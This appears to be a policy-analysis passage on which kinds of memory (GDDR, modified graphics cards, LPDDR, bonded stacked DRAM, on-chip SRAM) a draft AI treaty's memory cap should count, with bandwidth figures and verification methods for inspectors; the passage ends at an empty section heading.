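*Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*, a Sun Malaysia article relaying a Financial Times report, gives the thresholds that Intel passed on to its customers. A chip needed a licence if its total DRAM bandwidth reached 1,400 GB/s, its input-output bandwidth reached 1,100 GB/s, or the two together reached 1,700 GB/s. The DRAM threshold is only about a third of the H20's bandwidth, so "matching the H20" was a loose description of the rule.

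These thresholds did not exempt graphics memory. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, gets 1,792 GB/s from GDDR7, well over the 1,400 GB/s limit. Nvidia therefore had another reason to drop HBM, probably capacity. A single HBM3E stack supplies about 1,200 GB/s, so a chip under the limit can use only one, which holds at most 36 GB. GDDR7 offers much more capacity for the same bandwidth. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025) tied the change of memory directly to the April restrictions.

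The result was the RTX 6000D, a reduced version of a workstation card called the RTX PRO 6000. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a board with 28 memory chips instead of 32, which lowers the capacity from 96 GB to 84 GB. Nvidia also disabled part of the processor, and the processor's speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic fell from 126 to 97 trillion operations a second.

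Club386 gives the card's bandwidth as 1,570 GB/s, while Tom's Hardware gives about 1,398 GB/s. The card has 448 data wires, each of which would carry 28 gigabits a second at the higher figure and about 25 at the lower. The lower figure is more believable, because at 1,570 GB/s the card would have needed the licence that Nvidia designed it to avoid.

At 1,398 GB/s, the card was 2 GB/s under the limit. Nvidia had done much the same with arithmetic speed. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, the Chinese version of the RTX 5090 had a TPP of 4,750, against a limit of 4,800. Manufacturers are likely to design products that fall just under any numerical limit in a treaty.

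If a cap had counted only HBM, replacing an H20 with an RTX 6000D would have cut the counted memory from 96 GB to zero, even though the card's actual memory falls by only an eighth, to 84 GB. GDDR7 is a good substitute for HBM's capacity but only a partial one for its bandwidth, so the buyer does lose speed. An 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits could generate at most 250 tokens a second for one user on the H20, and about 87 on the RTX 6000D.

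### From unwanted card to six million orders

The RTX 6000D sold poorly, for reasons that are hard to separate. 3DTested put its price at about 50,000 yuan ($7,000), below the $10,000 to $12,000 that heise online's *Cat and mouse* gives for the H20. But Chinese buyers could get the RTX 5090, a gaming card, on the grey market for about half the price of the RTX 6000D. Tom's Hardware reports that the RTX 5090 also ran the same AI tasks faster by some measures. Stan (2026) adds in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Chinese companies were hoping for permission to buy something better.

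China's internet regulator then told companies in September 2025 to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had previously indicated that they would buy tens of thousands, so demand was not negligible. Global Trade Alert's *China*, the trade-policy database entry for the ban, shows no revocation date.

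A year later, Chinese companies were trying to buy far more of a very similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, than Nvidia could make. It also has 84 GB of GDDR7 and 1,398 GB/s of bandwidth, which suggests that the 1,400 GB/s line still mattered to Nvidia. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that those three companies ordered more than three million cards at about $11,400 each, and that total Chinese orders exceeded six million. According to Stan, the companies had given up hope that the restrictions would be relaxed and wanted the cards mainly for inference (running finished models).

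Most of these orders will go unfilled. Reuters' sources said Nvidia could make at most three million of the cards worldwide in 2027, and buyers might get 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, citing Bloomberg, puts deliveries over the next few months at about 1% of orders. Buyers who expect to get a small fraction of their order have a reason to order more than they need, so six million probably overstates real demand.

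Even so, 5% to 10% of six million is 300,000 to 600,000 cards. They would hold as much memory as 315,000 to 630,000 H100s, and an HBM-only count would include none of it.

GDDR was already common in data centres. Nvidia's L20 and L40S are server cards with 48 GB of graphics memory each, and TrendForce found steady demand for the L20 among Chinese cloud companies in 2025, for running models and for training small ones. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX PRO 6000D (B40) Blackwell GPUs* describes servers that hold up to eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. With eight cards, a server has 768 GB of GDDR7, so two of them would exceed a limit of 1,280 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 is also in demand outside China. Gizchina's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* (2026) reports that the card's price has risen 55% since its launch in March 2025.

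Some designers choose GDDR for technical reasons. In September 2025, Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, an accelerator with 128 GB of GDDR7. It is designed for prefill, which would make little use of expensive HBM. A cap that left out GDDR would make this kind of design attractive for other work too.

### Cards with doubled memory

A graphics card can also be given more memory after it leaves the factory. The best-known example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card sold with 24 GB. Workshops in China rebuild it with 48 GB for people who want to run AI models. 3DTested mentions modified versions of the newer RTX 5090 in China with much more memory. There is no reliable count of these cards.

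Nvidia charges so much more for cards with extra memory that a workshop can add memory to a gaming card, undercut Nvidia by a wide margin and still make money. According to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*, the RTX PRO 5500 and the RTX 5090 use the same processor with the same number of active cores. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB and launched at $1,999. The RTX PRO 5500 has 84 GB, and an American reseller lists it at $17,999. The professional card has other advantages, such as error-correcting memory, but TechRadar judges that the extra 52 GB costs far less than the $16,000 difference in price.

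Extra memory lets a card hold larger models, but it does not make a single conversation faster. Llama 3 70B takes 35 GB at four bits per parameter, which is too much for the 24 GB RTX 4090. The 48 GB version holds it with 13 GB to spare, enough for a conversation of roughly 40,000 tokens. Both versions should have about the same bandwidth, 1,008 GB/s, because the added memory shares the existing connections to the processor. At that bandwidth, the 48 GB card could generate at most about 29 tokens a second with this model when the conversation is short.

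The modified card can also serve more people at once. Llama 3 8B occupies 16 GB at 16 bits, and each conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 1 GB of KV cache, so an ordinary RTX 4090 has room for seven such conversations and a modified one for thirty. With the same processor, the modified card can generate a combined maximum of about 640 tokens a second, roughly twice the ordinary card's 300, though each user gets slower replies.

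Doubling a card's memory doesn't change its bandwidth, so a limit on bandwidth alone would miss the modification. Among factory-made cards, the RTX PRO 5500 has more than two and a half times the memory of the RTX 5090 but 22% less bandwidth, so it would count for less under a bandwidth limit.

### Forty-seven cards

The draft treaty's two limits show how much depends on the definition. An RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,285, consistent with 3DTested's remark that the card exceeded the 4,800 limit by about 10%. Forty-seven of them have a combined TPP of 248,395, just under the treaty's computing limit of 253,184 (16 H100-equivalents). A forty-eighth would raise the total to 253,680 and make the group a covered cluster.

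As sold, the 47 cards hold 1,128 GB, which is also under the 1,280 GB memory limit, so their owner would not have to move them to a monitored facility. With doubled memory they hold 2,256 GB, which is over the limit if GDDR counts, even though nobody has added a processor. If only HBM counts, the cards' memory total is zero with or without the modification, and the owner can keep them outside monitoring.

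At 16 bytes per parameter, the modification raises the largest model whose training state fits in the group's memory from about 70 billion parameters to 141 billion, compared with the 80 billion that 1,280 GB allows. Modifying seven of the 47 cards would be enough to exceed 1,280 GB, because seven cards with doubled memory and forty ordinary ones hold 1,296 GB.

The table compares these cards with others. "Full reads" is the number of times per second a processor could read its entire memory. The figure for the RTX PRO 5500 under the computing limit assumes that its TPP is below 4,800, as would be required to sell the card in China.

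| Card | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Full reads per second | Most cards under the computing limit | Most cards under 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (HBM) | 80 | 3,350 | 42 | 16 | 16 |
| RTX 4090 as sold | 24 | 1,008 | 42 | 47 | 53 |
| RTX 4090 with doubled memory | 48 | 1,008 | 21 | 47 | 26 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | 56 | 37 | 40 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 84 | 1,398 | 17 | at least 52 | 15 |

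Measured by how many times per second a device can read its entire memory, graphics memory belongs with HBM, which is a strong argument for counting GDDR. An ordinary RTX 4090 matches an H100 on this measure, and an RTX 5090 exceeds it. Even the slow 84 GB cards are about twenty times faster than a 64 GB DDR5 server module, which runs at 51 GB/s and manages less than one full read a second.

As the last two columns show, owners of unmodified RTX 4090s or 5090s reach the computing limit first, so counting their GDDR adds nothing to their obligations. Counting GDDR mainly affects owners of cards with a lot of memory for their arithmetic speed. The RTX PRO 5500 is the clearest case. The computing limit alone would let an owner keep at least 52 of these cards outside monitoring, with about 4,400 GB of memory in total, and the memory limit would reduce that to 15 cards.

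### Gaming computers, privacy and slow links

The obvious objection to counting GDDR is that gaming cards contain so much of it. If a country had 30 million gaming cards with an average of 12 GB each, they would hold as much memory as 4.5 million H100s. Including them would make a national total useless, because a rise in gaming card sales could hide a large AI build-up. Checking the total would also mean asking people what cards they have at home.

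A threshold for each cluster avoids most of this. One RTX 5090's memory is 2.5% of the 1,280 GB limit, so a person would need 41 cards to exceed it. Inspectors would have no reason to visit homes, and governments would have no reason to register single cards. If a treaty also sets national totals, those should include GDDR only in clusters large enough to need monitoring.

Some places that do no AI work would still exceed the limit. An internet café with 107 gaming computers, each with a 12 GB card, has 1,284 GB in one room. The computing limit would have allowed about 300 older cards such as the RTX 3060, so the memory limit would create a new burden for a café that uses them. Drafters could exclude enclosures that contain a single consumer card and connect to the others at no more than 1 gigabit a second, which is normal for a café and very slow for AI.

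Slow links also lead to a different objection, that gaming cards cannot work together well enough to be worth counting. The RTX 4090 lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between processors, and instead uses PCIe, the ordinary slot on a computer's main board. PCIe gives it about 32 GB/s in each direction, compared with 450 GB/s for an H100 using NVLink. The slower link affects training most, because the cards have to combine their gradients after every step.

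A rough calculation suggests that this slows training but does not prevent it. To combine 16 GB of gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model, each card has to send about 32 GB per step, which takes one second over PCIe. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, a step that covers a million tokens needs 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations. At a third of their theoretical speed, 47 cards would take about nine seconds to perform them. Communication would then add roughly a tenth to the training time, or more if the network between servers is slower than PCIe. Over the café's 1-gigabit network, the same exchange would take more than four minutes, so an exemption based on slow links is reasonably safe.

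An exemption for slow networks is only reasonably safe, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training could let many small sites carry out a large run together. They conclude that a treaty between hostile states may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The exemption should therefore have an expiry date or a regular review.

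The objection about slow links is much weaker for running models. A model that fits on one card needs no link to any other, and doubling a card's memory lets more models fit. Scher and Thiergart themselves suggest restricting the links into and out of groups of chips to stop training while still allowing text inference. If a cap is meant to limit inference as well as training, slow links are not a good reason to leave GDDR out.

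The question of enforcement is harder to answer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that finding hidden sites becomes intractable as the size of a forbidden site falls. It reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Forty-seven RTX 4090s draw about 21 kilowatts at full power, nearly 500 times less than that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident in tracking new chips from the factory, partly because so few companies make HBM or do the advanced packaging it needs. Gaming cards need neither, and the paper's analysis excludes consumer GPUs.

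The supply of GDDR7 is also concentrated. TrendForce estimated Samsung's share at up to 70% in 2025. But counting chips at Samsung's factories would not show which went to gamers and which to data centers. Governments could learn more by requiring sellers to report large orders. That would catch a purchase of a thousand cards or three million, but not a buyer who gradually collects 47 from different shops.

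The draft treaty's computing limit has the same weakness. It already applies to a group of 48 RTX 4090s, which inspectors would find just as hard to locate. Leaving out GDDR would not solve the problem and would exempt the large, visible purchases that a treaty could control.

### The maker's specification or the memory on the card

A count could take each card's memory from the manufacturer's specification or from an inspection of the card. Using the specification is convenient because an inspector can note the model number and look up the capacity without opening anything or interrupting the owner's work. The specification is usually accurate for HBM, because owners cannot easily change the stacks.

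Relying on the specification fails for graphics cards, because an inspector would record 1,128 GB for both groups of 47 cards. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, but counting the chips would not distinguish the two groups either.

The processor's name doesn't reliably show how much memory a card has either. Nvidia sells the processor used in the RTX 5090 on cards with 32 GB, 84 GB or 96 GB, and 3DTested reported a leak in June 2025 of a Chinese version with 24 GB. A rule that assigned one capacity to each type of processor could be wrong by a factor of four.

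A cap should therefore count the memory actually on the card. The definition could read: "The memory of an accelerator is the combined capacity of all DRAM attached to it, whether or not the owner has enabled it. Inspectors may presume that this equals the maker's specification unless they find more." Disabled memory should count because an owner could switch off half of a card's memory in software before an inspection and switch it back on afterwards. If some memory has failed, the owner can replace the card or accept the higher count.

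A program can fill a card's memory with random data and read it back, which proves that the card has at least that much memory. The test cannot prove that the card has no more, because modified control software might hide the rest. To rule out hidden memory, someone has to read the part numbers on the memory chips.

Opening every card in a large data centre would be slow, but opening a random sample would usually be enough. Suppose an owner has doubled the memory on seven of 47 cards, the fewest that would break the limit, and hidden the change from software. An inspector who opens ten cards at random has about an 84% chance of finding at least one of the seven, and opening fifteen raises that to about 95%. If the inspector finds a modified card, they should open all the others.

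## Low-power memory and stacked memory that is not standard HBM

A limit on HBM could miss some AI accelerators as well as graphics cards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, and that half will probably use slower memory instead of HBM. At 128 GB each, those 750,000 chips would hold as much memory as 1.2 million H100s.

A definition based on the name "HBM" can exclude two kinds of memory close to the processor. One is LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, which can also serve as an accelerator's main memory. The other is DRAM stacked in a way that the industry standard for HBM does not cover.

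### Accelerators that use phone memory

Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, plans to use far more LPDDR per card than its rivals. It lists the *AI200* with 768 GB of LPDDR5X per card and 414 TB/s of bandwidth for a rack of 56 cards, or about 7.4 TB/s per card. Each card would have nearly ten times the memory and more than twice the bandwidth of an H100.

Each LPDDR package is slow, so Qualcomm presumably uses many of them. Even with the wider LPDDR5X packages, which run at 75 GB/s each, a card would need about 99, each holding roughly 8 GB. These packages are far below the US density threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre. But the card could exceed the other US limit, 6,500 GB/s of total DRAM bandwidth, if all its memory serves one processor.

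Qualcomm's website marks both the AI200 and the AI250 as "Active", although the AI250 is not due until 2027. TechInformed gives 2026 as the target for the AI200. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, wrote earlier in 2026 that neither card had shipped and that Qualcomm had not published their arithmetic speed. Without that speed, nobody can work out how many cards the draft treaty's computing limit would allow. The treaty's 1,280 GB memory limit would allow one card if LPDDR counts, and any number if it does not.

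TechInformed reports that the Saudi company Humain intends to deploy up to 200 megawatts of AI200 and AI250 racks. At 140 kilowatts per rack, that is about 1,400 racks, which would together hold as much memory as 750,000 H100s.

Qualcomm also publishes conflicting figures for the memory in a rack. The product page lists 43 TB, which matches 56 cards of 768 GB, while Qualcomm's *Inference‑first architecture built for hyperscale* gives 38.6 TB. The difference is more than three times the treaty's limit, which is another reason to count installed memory instead of relying on a specification.

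Intel's Crescent Island is a cheaper LPDDR accelerator. ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU* (2026) describes a 350-watt card that Intel will sell with 160 GB and that other manufacturers can build with up to 480 GB. Tom's Hardware notes that eight of the larger cards would put 3.8 TB in one server. TechSpot expects general availability in 2027, after customers receive samples in the second half of 2026.

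Intel has not disclosed the bandwidth. TechSpot reports a leaked figure of 684 GB/s from 640 data wires at 10.7 gigabits a second each, but 640 wires at that speed would carry 856 GB/s. Either the memory runs more slowly or someone made an arithmetic mistake. The calculations below use 684 GB/s because it falls within ServeTheHome's guess of 650 to 700 GB/s.

If Huawei's Ascend 950PR uses LPDDR, it is the LPDDR accelerator most likely to exist in large numbers already. Huawei was mass-producing it in early 2026, with 128 GB of a proprietary memory called HiBL 1.0 and 1.6 TB/s of bandwidth. The Atlas 350, a server card based on it, has 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. However, Tom's Hardware and TrendForce both describe HiBL as Huawei's own HBM.

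Epoch AI doubts that the memory is HBM. A purported photograph of the chip shows memory modules too far from the processor dies for HBM, and the bandwidth is half what Huawei's older Ascend 910C gets from the same capacity. Epoch AI thinks the memory is closer to LPDDR, or a custom design from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. This seems more likely, because CXMT could make plenty of LPDDR at the time but very little HBM.

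### Desktops with one pool of memory

Some desktop computers also run AI models from LPDDR. Nvidia's DGX Spark, released in 2025, and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo each have up to 128 GB that the CPU and GPU share, with about 273 and 256 GB/s of bandwidth respectively. The Mac Studio that Apple released in 2025 came with up to 512 GB of LPDDR5, the predecessor of LPDDR5X, at 819 GB/s.

Some machines with a shared memory pool let the owner change in software how much of it the GPU can use, so a cap that counts these machines should count the whole pool.

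Counting the pool could also make the cap far too broad. Three of the largest Mac Studios hold 1,536 GB, more than the treaty's limit of 1,280 GB, though their combined memory bandwidth is less than that of one H100. Most laptop processors include a small GPU, so an office with 81 laptops of 16 GB each would also exceed the limit. The exemption suggested for internet cafés would cover the laptops if they use an ordinary office network.

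### What slower memory is good for

The table compares these machines with HBM accelerators. "Full reads" is again the number of times per second that a processor could read its entire memory. The last column shows the maximum speed for one user of Llama 3 70B at four bits per parameter in a short conversation.

| Device | Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Full reads per second | Tokens per second |
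|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | HBM4 | 288 | 22,000 | 76 | 629 |
| Nvidia H100 | HBM | 80 | 3,350 | 42 | 96 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | HBM | 128 | 3,200 | 25 | 91 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 | 1,600 | 13 | 46 |
| Qualcomm AI200 | LPDDR5X | 768 | 7,393 | 10 | 211 |
| Intel Crescent Island | LPDDR5X | 160 | 684 | 4.3 | 20 |
| Intel Crescent Island, largest | LPDDR5X | 480 | 684 | 1.4 | 20 |
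| Nvidia DGX Spark | LPDDR5X | 128 | 273 | 2.1 | 8 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | LPDDR5X | 128 | 256 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Apple Mac Studio, largest | LPDDR5 | 512 | 819 | 1.6 | 23 |

Most people read at about five tokens a second, so even the small desktops can keep up with one reader, but these desktops are too slow for long automated tasks. A DGX Spark would need at least 21 minutes to write 10,000 tokens with this model, while an AI200 could do it in under a minute.

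Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, but it can still decode fast enough for interactive use. Epoch AI compares it to Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which has similar bandwidth from graphics memory, so a cap that counts one should probably count the other.

Mixture-of-experts models suit LPDDR much better than dense models do, and Intel uses this as an argument for Crescent Island. Intel compares the dense Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. It finds that Kimi K2's weights take about seven times as much memory, but that the model reads only a quarter as much data per token.

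Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up 500 GB and each token requires reading 16 GB. One AI200 could hold the model and generate up to about 460 tokens a second. Two of the largest Crescent Islands could generate about 43 tokens a second if each held half of the layers and ran them in turn. Storing the weights on H100s would take seven chips.

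Software can further speed up models that run on slow memory. In speculative decoding, a quick method drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Intel reports that 2.9 to 4.9 tokens survive each check. At 2.9, the two Crescent Islands could in theory reach about 124 tokens a second. The real gain would be smaller, because checking several tokens means reading more of the model's experts. Still, memory that seems too slow to matter when a treaty is signed could become useful later without any change in hardware.

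The AI200 and Crescent Island are designed for inference, so LPDDR matters less to a cap aimed only at conventional training. Both chips could still generate the answers used in reinforcement learning.

Bandwidth per gigabyte would be a poor way to separate these machines from HBM accelerators, even though the table shows a clear gap, because adding memory lowers the ratio. If a cap counted only memory that can be read in full more than twice per second, it would include the 160 GB Crescent Island but not the 480 GB version, so an owner could escape the cap by buying more memory. Total bandwidth per processor does not have this problem.

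### Stacks outside the standard

Huawei's faster chip, the Ascend 950DT, has 144 GB of another proprietary memory, HiZQ 2.0, and 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Epoch AI treats HiZQ as HBM in four stacks. Each stack would then supply about 1,000 GB/s and would need an area of more than 500 mm² to fall below the US density threshold. TrendForce (2025) puts the HBM stacks on an earlier Huawei chip at about 85 mm² each. A density test would therefore almost certainly cover HiZQ, regardless of its name.

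Whether HiBL exceeds the threshold is less certain. Its 1,600 GB/s would be below the threshold if its memory packages covered more than 800 mm² in total, but Huawei has not published their area. An inspector could find out by opening one card and measuring the packages.

It is also unclear who makes this memory. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that Huawei ships its own HBM without naming a source, and that no Chinese company makes HBM in volume yet. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT has begun making standard HBM3E, but only in small quantities. One of the main attractions of an HBM cap is that stacks can be counted at the factory, which would not work for memory whose factory is unknown.

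Other companies are moving the DRAM from beside the processor to directly above or below it. HBM connects along the processor's edge. Doubling a die's width and height quadruples the area available for arithmetic units but only doubles the length of its edge. Bonding DRAM to the face of the die lets the number of memory connections grow with area too. Manufacturers usually use hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on the two pieces of silicon directly and fits far more connections into the same space than solder does.

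Bonding also saves energy. According to AMD's comparison in *Processor Memory Integration* (Wittig, 2026), moving one bit takes about 12 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) from memory on the circuit board, 3.5 from HBM and 0.2 from hybrid-bonded memory. The American start-up d-Matrix is aiming for 100 TB/s with its Raptor accelerator, which puts logic on top of custom DRAM, according to Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth*. At AMD's rates, delivering that bandwidth would take about 2,800 watts from HBM and 160 from bonded DRAM.

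A cap that counted only standard HBM would miss the memory in the DF1000, a chip that the Shanghai start-up Dongfang Suanxin unveiled in July 2026. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the chip has 6.4 TB/s of bandwidth from hybrid-bonded DRAM and performs 520 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The company makes it entirely within China, on a 14-nanometre process several generations behind Nvidia's. *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (TrendForce, 2026) notes that the company claims more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H200.

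Those specifications give the DF1000 a TPP of 8,320, about half that of an H100. An owner could keep 30 DF1000s without exceeding the draft treaty's computing limit. Their combined bandwidth would be 192 TB/s, compared with 54 TB/s for sixteen H100s. If only HBM counted, the memory limit would not apply to the DF1000s.

A density test would catch the DF1000 if inspectors measured the area of its memory, which would have to cover more than 3,200 mm² to escape the test. That is nearly four times the area of the largest die that chipmakers can print. But if inspectors used the area of the whole package, as the US rule requires for stacks already inside one, the DF1000 would escape in a package 57 mm on a side, and large AI packages already reach that size. The US rule would probably exempt the DF1000 anyway, because the package's dominant function is processing.

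### When the processor is inside the memory

Qualcomm's next card, the AI250, raises a different problem. It uses what Qualcomm calls High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), which puts a layer of logic beneath stacked LPDDR. That layer does the most data-intensive work and sends only the results to the main processor. Qualcomm's *AI250* lists the same 768 GB per card as the AI200 but 133 TB/s of "effective" bandwidth, eighteen times the AI200's figure.

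SemiAccurate's *Qualcomm’s 2026 Investor Day Has Hidden Goodies* (2026) dismisses HBC as hardly a new technology. HBC could still matter to a treaty even if it isn't new. Digital Citizen's *Qualcomm HBC Uses Stacked Compute and LPDDR to Target AI Memory Bottlenecks* says the AI250 is expected in 2027 and a second generation of HBC in 2028.

The 133 TB/s is the bandwidth inside the stacks. Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* (2026) explains that HBM has about the same bandwidth inside the stack as at its connection to the processor, whereas HBC has many times more inside. If the connection leaving the stacks were only as fast as the AI200's memory, the card's bandwidth would be either 133 or 7.4 TB/s, depending on where an inspector measured it. The card would pass the density test at 133 TB/s even if memory covered all of it, but might not at 7.4 TB/s.

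A treaty should therefore define bandwidth as the rate at which any processing circuit can read the DRAM, wherever that circuit is. Otherwise a designer could lower a chip's official bandwidth by moving processing circuits closer to the DRAM, even though this would improve the chip.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area at which density would equal 2 (mm²) | Would a density test catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
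| HiBL 1.0, Ascend 950PR | 1,600 | 800 | Unknown, because the area is unpublished |
| HiZQ 2.0, one stack | about 1,000 | 500 | Yes, if the stacks are anywhere near normal size |
| DF1000 | 6,400 | 3,200 | Yes by memory area, perhaps not by package area |
| Raptor (target) | 100,000 | 50,000 | Yes |
| HBC, one AI250 card | 133,000 inside the stacks | 66,500 | Yes inside, uncertain at the connection |
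| CXMT custom DRAM | Unpublished | Unknown | Unknown |

### CXMT's custom DRAM

*China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, July 2026) relays a Korean report that CXMT is turning to custom stacked DRAM because US rules keep it from buying HBM equipment. Chinese chip companies reportedly have several sample chips and are working on projects with customers. It is still unknown whether the designs can match HBM for inference, or how many working chips a production line would yield. *CXMT Could Give Apple One More Reason To Pursue A DRAM Partnership* (July 2026) describes a pilot line in Hefei where CXMT is apparently testing hybrid bonding between whole wafers.

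Neither the bandwidth nor the area of this memory has been published, so it is unclear whether a density test would catch it. A manufacturer could avoid the test by spreading the bandwidth over a large area. DRAM bonded across an 850 mm² processor at 1.9 GB/s per square millimetre would be just under the threshold but would still supply about 1,600 GB/s, as much as the Ascend 950PR has. Density is a good measure for HBM partly because space along the processor's edge is scarce. Bonded memory can use the processor's whole face, so its total bandwidth can be high even when its density is low.

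The manufacturer would have to slow the memory deliberately, since bonding normally gives much higher densities. That would waste most of bonding's advantage, but it might be worthwhile if the memory then did not count toward a cap. Nvidia's 1,398 GB/s card shows that companies design products around such thresholds.

Bonded DRAM may also be harder to control at its source than HBM. Epoch AI finds that US export controls cover some equipment for making vertical wires through silicon, but not the machines that align and bond wafers. Interest in bonded DRAM extends beyond China. *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that a Taiwanese designer plans to ship DRAM bonded directly to processors in 2027. CXMT's second alternative to HBM is faster LPDDR. The company was due to begin mass production of LPDDR6 in the second half of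 2026, according to *CXMT Puts the Spotlight on 'Low-Power DRAM,' an HBM Alternative* (Kim, 2026).

### Name, construction or performance

A drafter can define the memory that counts by what it is called, how it is built or how fast it is.

A definition by name is the easiest to check, because an official can compare a datasheet with a list without opening a package or running a test. This works for the three big HBM makers, whose customers want parts that meet the published standard. It fails on most of the products above. A definition that names only HBM would miss Qualcomm's HBC and Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000, which is advertised as free of HBM. It could also count HiBL because people call it HBM, even if it is a form of LPDDR. A treaty could add names to its list, but new memory would stay outside the cap until governments agreed on each addition.

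A construction test would look for stacked DRAM with vertical connections. An inspector could apply it to a sample without running the chip or trusting the manufacturer's figures. It is the only one of the three tests that could cover CXMT's custom DRAM today, before anyone knows that memory's speed. It would also work on loose stacks in a warehouse.

However, a test worded too narrowly would miss some stacked memory. A test that required two or more DRAM dies would miss a single die bonded to a processor. A test that counted only vias, the vertical wires through silicon, could also miss it, because data can cross directly between the copper pads. A test that required an interposer would exclude HBC. A Qualcomm executive told Tom's Hardware that HBC does not use one.

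Loose wording would also cover too much. It would include many phones, which have a memory package soldered on top of the processor. It would also include some large server modules, which contain DRAM dies stacked and joined by vias but are no faster than other server memory. But any construction test based on vertical connections would miss the AI200, whose LPDDR has more than twice the bandwidth of an H100.

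A performance test covers the AI200 and would apply to future products without a new list of names. It also fits the cap's purpose most closely. But it needs a threshold that will become outdated as software improves, a rule about where to measure, and a way to verify the result. Running a program that reads the memory shows only that the memory can run at least as fast as measured, because an owner can slow the chip down before the inspection. The program also can't run on a loose stack, which has no processor.

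The best rule would probably count memory by its speed and presume that memory built in certain ways is fast enough to count. A clause could read: "DRAM counts if an accelerator's total bandwidth to its DRAM exceeds the stated speed. DRAM joined by vias or directly bonded pads, and built to share a package with a processor, is presumed to count unless its owner shows that it cannot exceed that speed." The second sentence covers HiZQ, the DF1000, HBC and probably CXMT's new memory. It leaves out phone packages joined by solder, and it leaves out stacked server modules because they do not share a package with a processor.

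Whether LPDDR counts then depends on the speed threshold. At a threshold of 1,000 GB/s, the AI200 and the Ascend 950PR would count, while Crescent Island and the desktops would not. Someone could then put 3.8 TB of uncounted memory in a single Crescent Island server. At 500 GB/s, that server would count, but so would the largest Mac Studio.

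## Chips that keep models in on-chip SRAM

Graphics memory, low-power memory and bonded stacks are all DRAM, so one clause can cover them. That clause would not cover Cerebras's wafer-scale engine or the language processing unit (LPU), which the American start-up Groq designed and Nvidia now sells. These two families of accelerator keep a model's weights in SRAM on the processor itself. This gap matters because OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras by 2028.

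### How a model runs from SRAM

A GPU rereads the model's weights from HBM for every token, while an SRAM system loads them once and leaves them in place. Each die or wafer holds part of the model, and only the activations move from one to the next. For Llama 3 70B, the activations come to about 16 KB per token, compared with 140 GB of weights.

Cerebras divides a model's layers among wafers, an arrangement that Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, compares to an assembly line. The first wafer runs the first layers and passes its results to the second, and so on until the last wafer produces the token. A single request would leave most of the wafers idle, so Cerebras processes many requests at once, each at a different stage.

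Cerebras has little choice about this layout. *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026) puts the bandwidth between a WSE-3 wafer and the outside world at 150 GB/s, a sixth of the bandwidth between an Nvidia Blackwell GPU and its neighbours. Loading Llama 3 70B's weights onto the wafer at that rate would take 0.9 seconds for each token.

Groq's chips have only 500 MB of SRAM each, so a large model needs thousands of them. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) explains that each chip is both a processor and a router. Software schedules every calculation and transfer in advance, which lets the chips work as one large processor. Nvidia puts 256 of them in a rack called the LPX, for a total of 128 GB of SRAM and 40 PB/s of bandwidth (1 PB is 1,000 TB).

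These systems usually work beside machines with plenty of DRAM. In Nvidia's design, Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decoding, and the LPUs do the rest of the decoding. AMD plans a similar service in which its GPUs process prompts and Cerebras wafers generate the answers. The SRAM systems also come with slower memory for data that does not fit in SRAM. Nvidia lists 12 TB of DDR5 in each LPX rack, nearly a hundred times the rack's SRAM, and Cerebras supplies a server with 6 TB of DDR5 for offloaded KV cache.

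### Current products and their speeds

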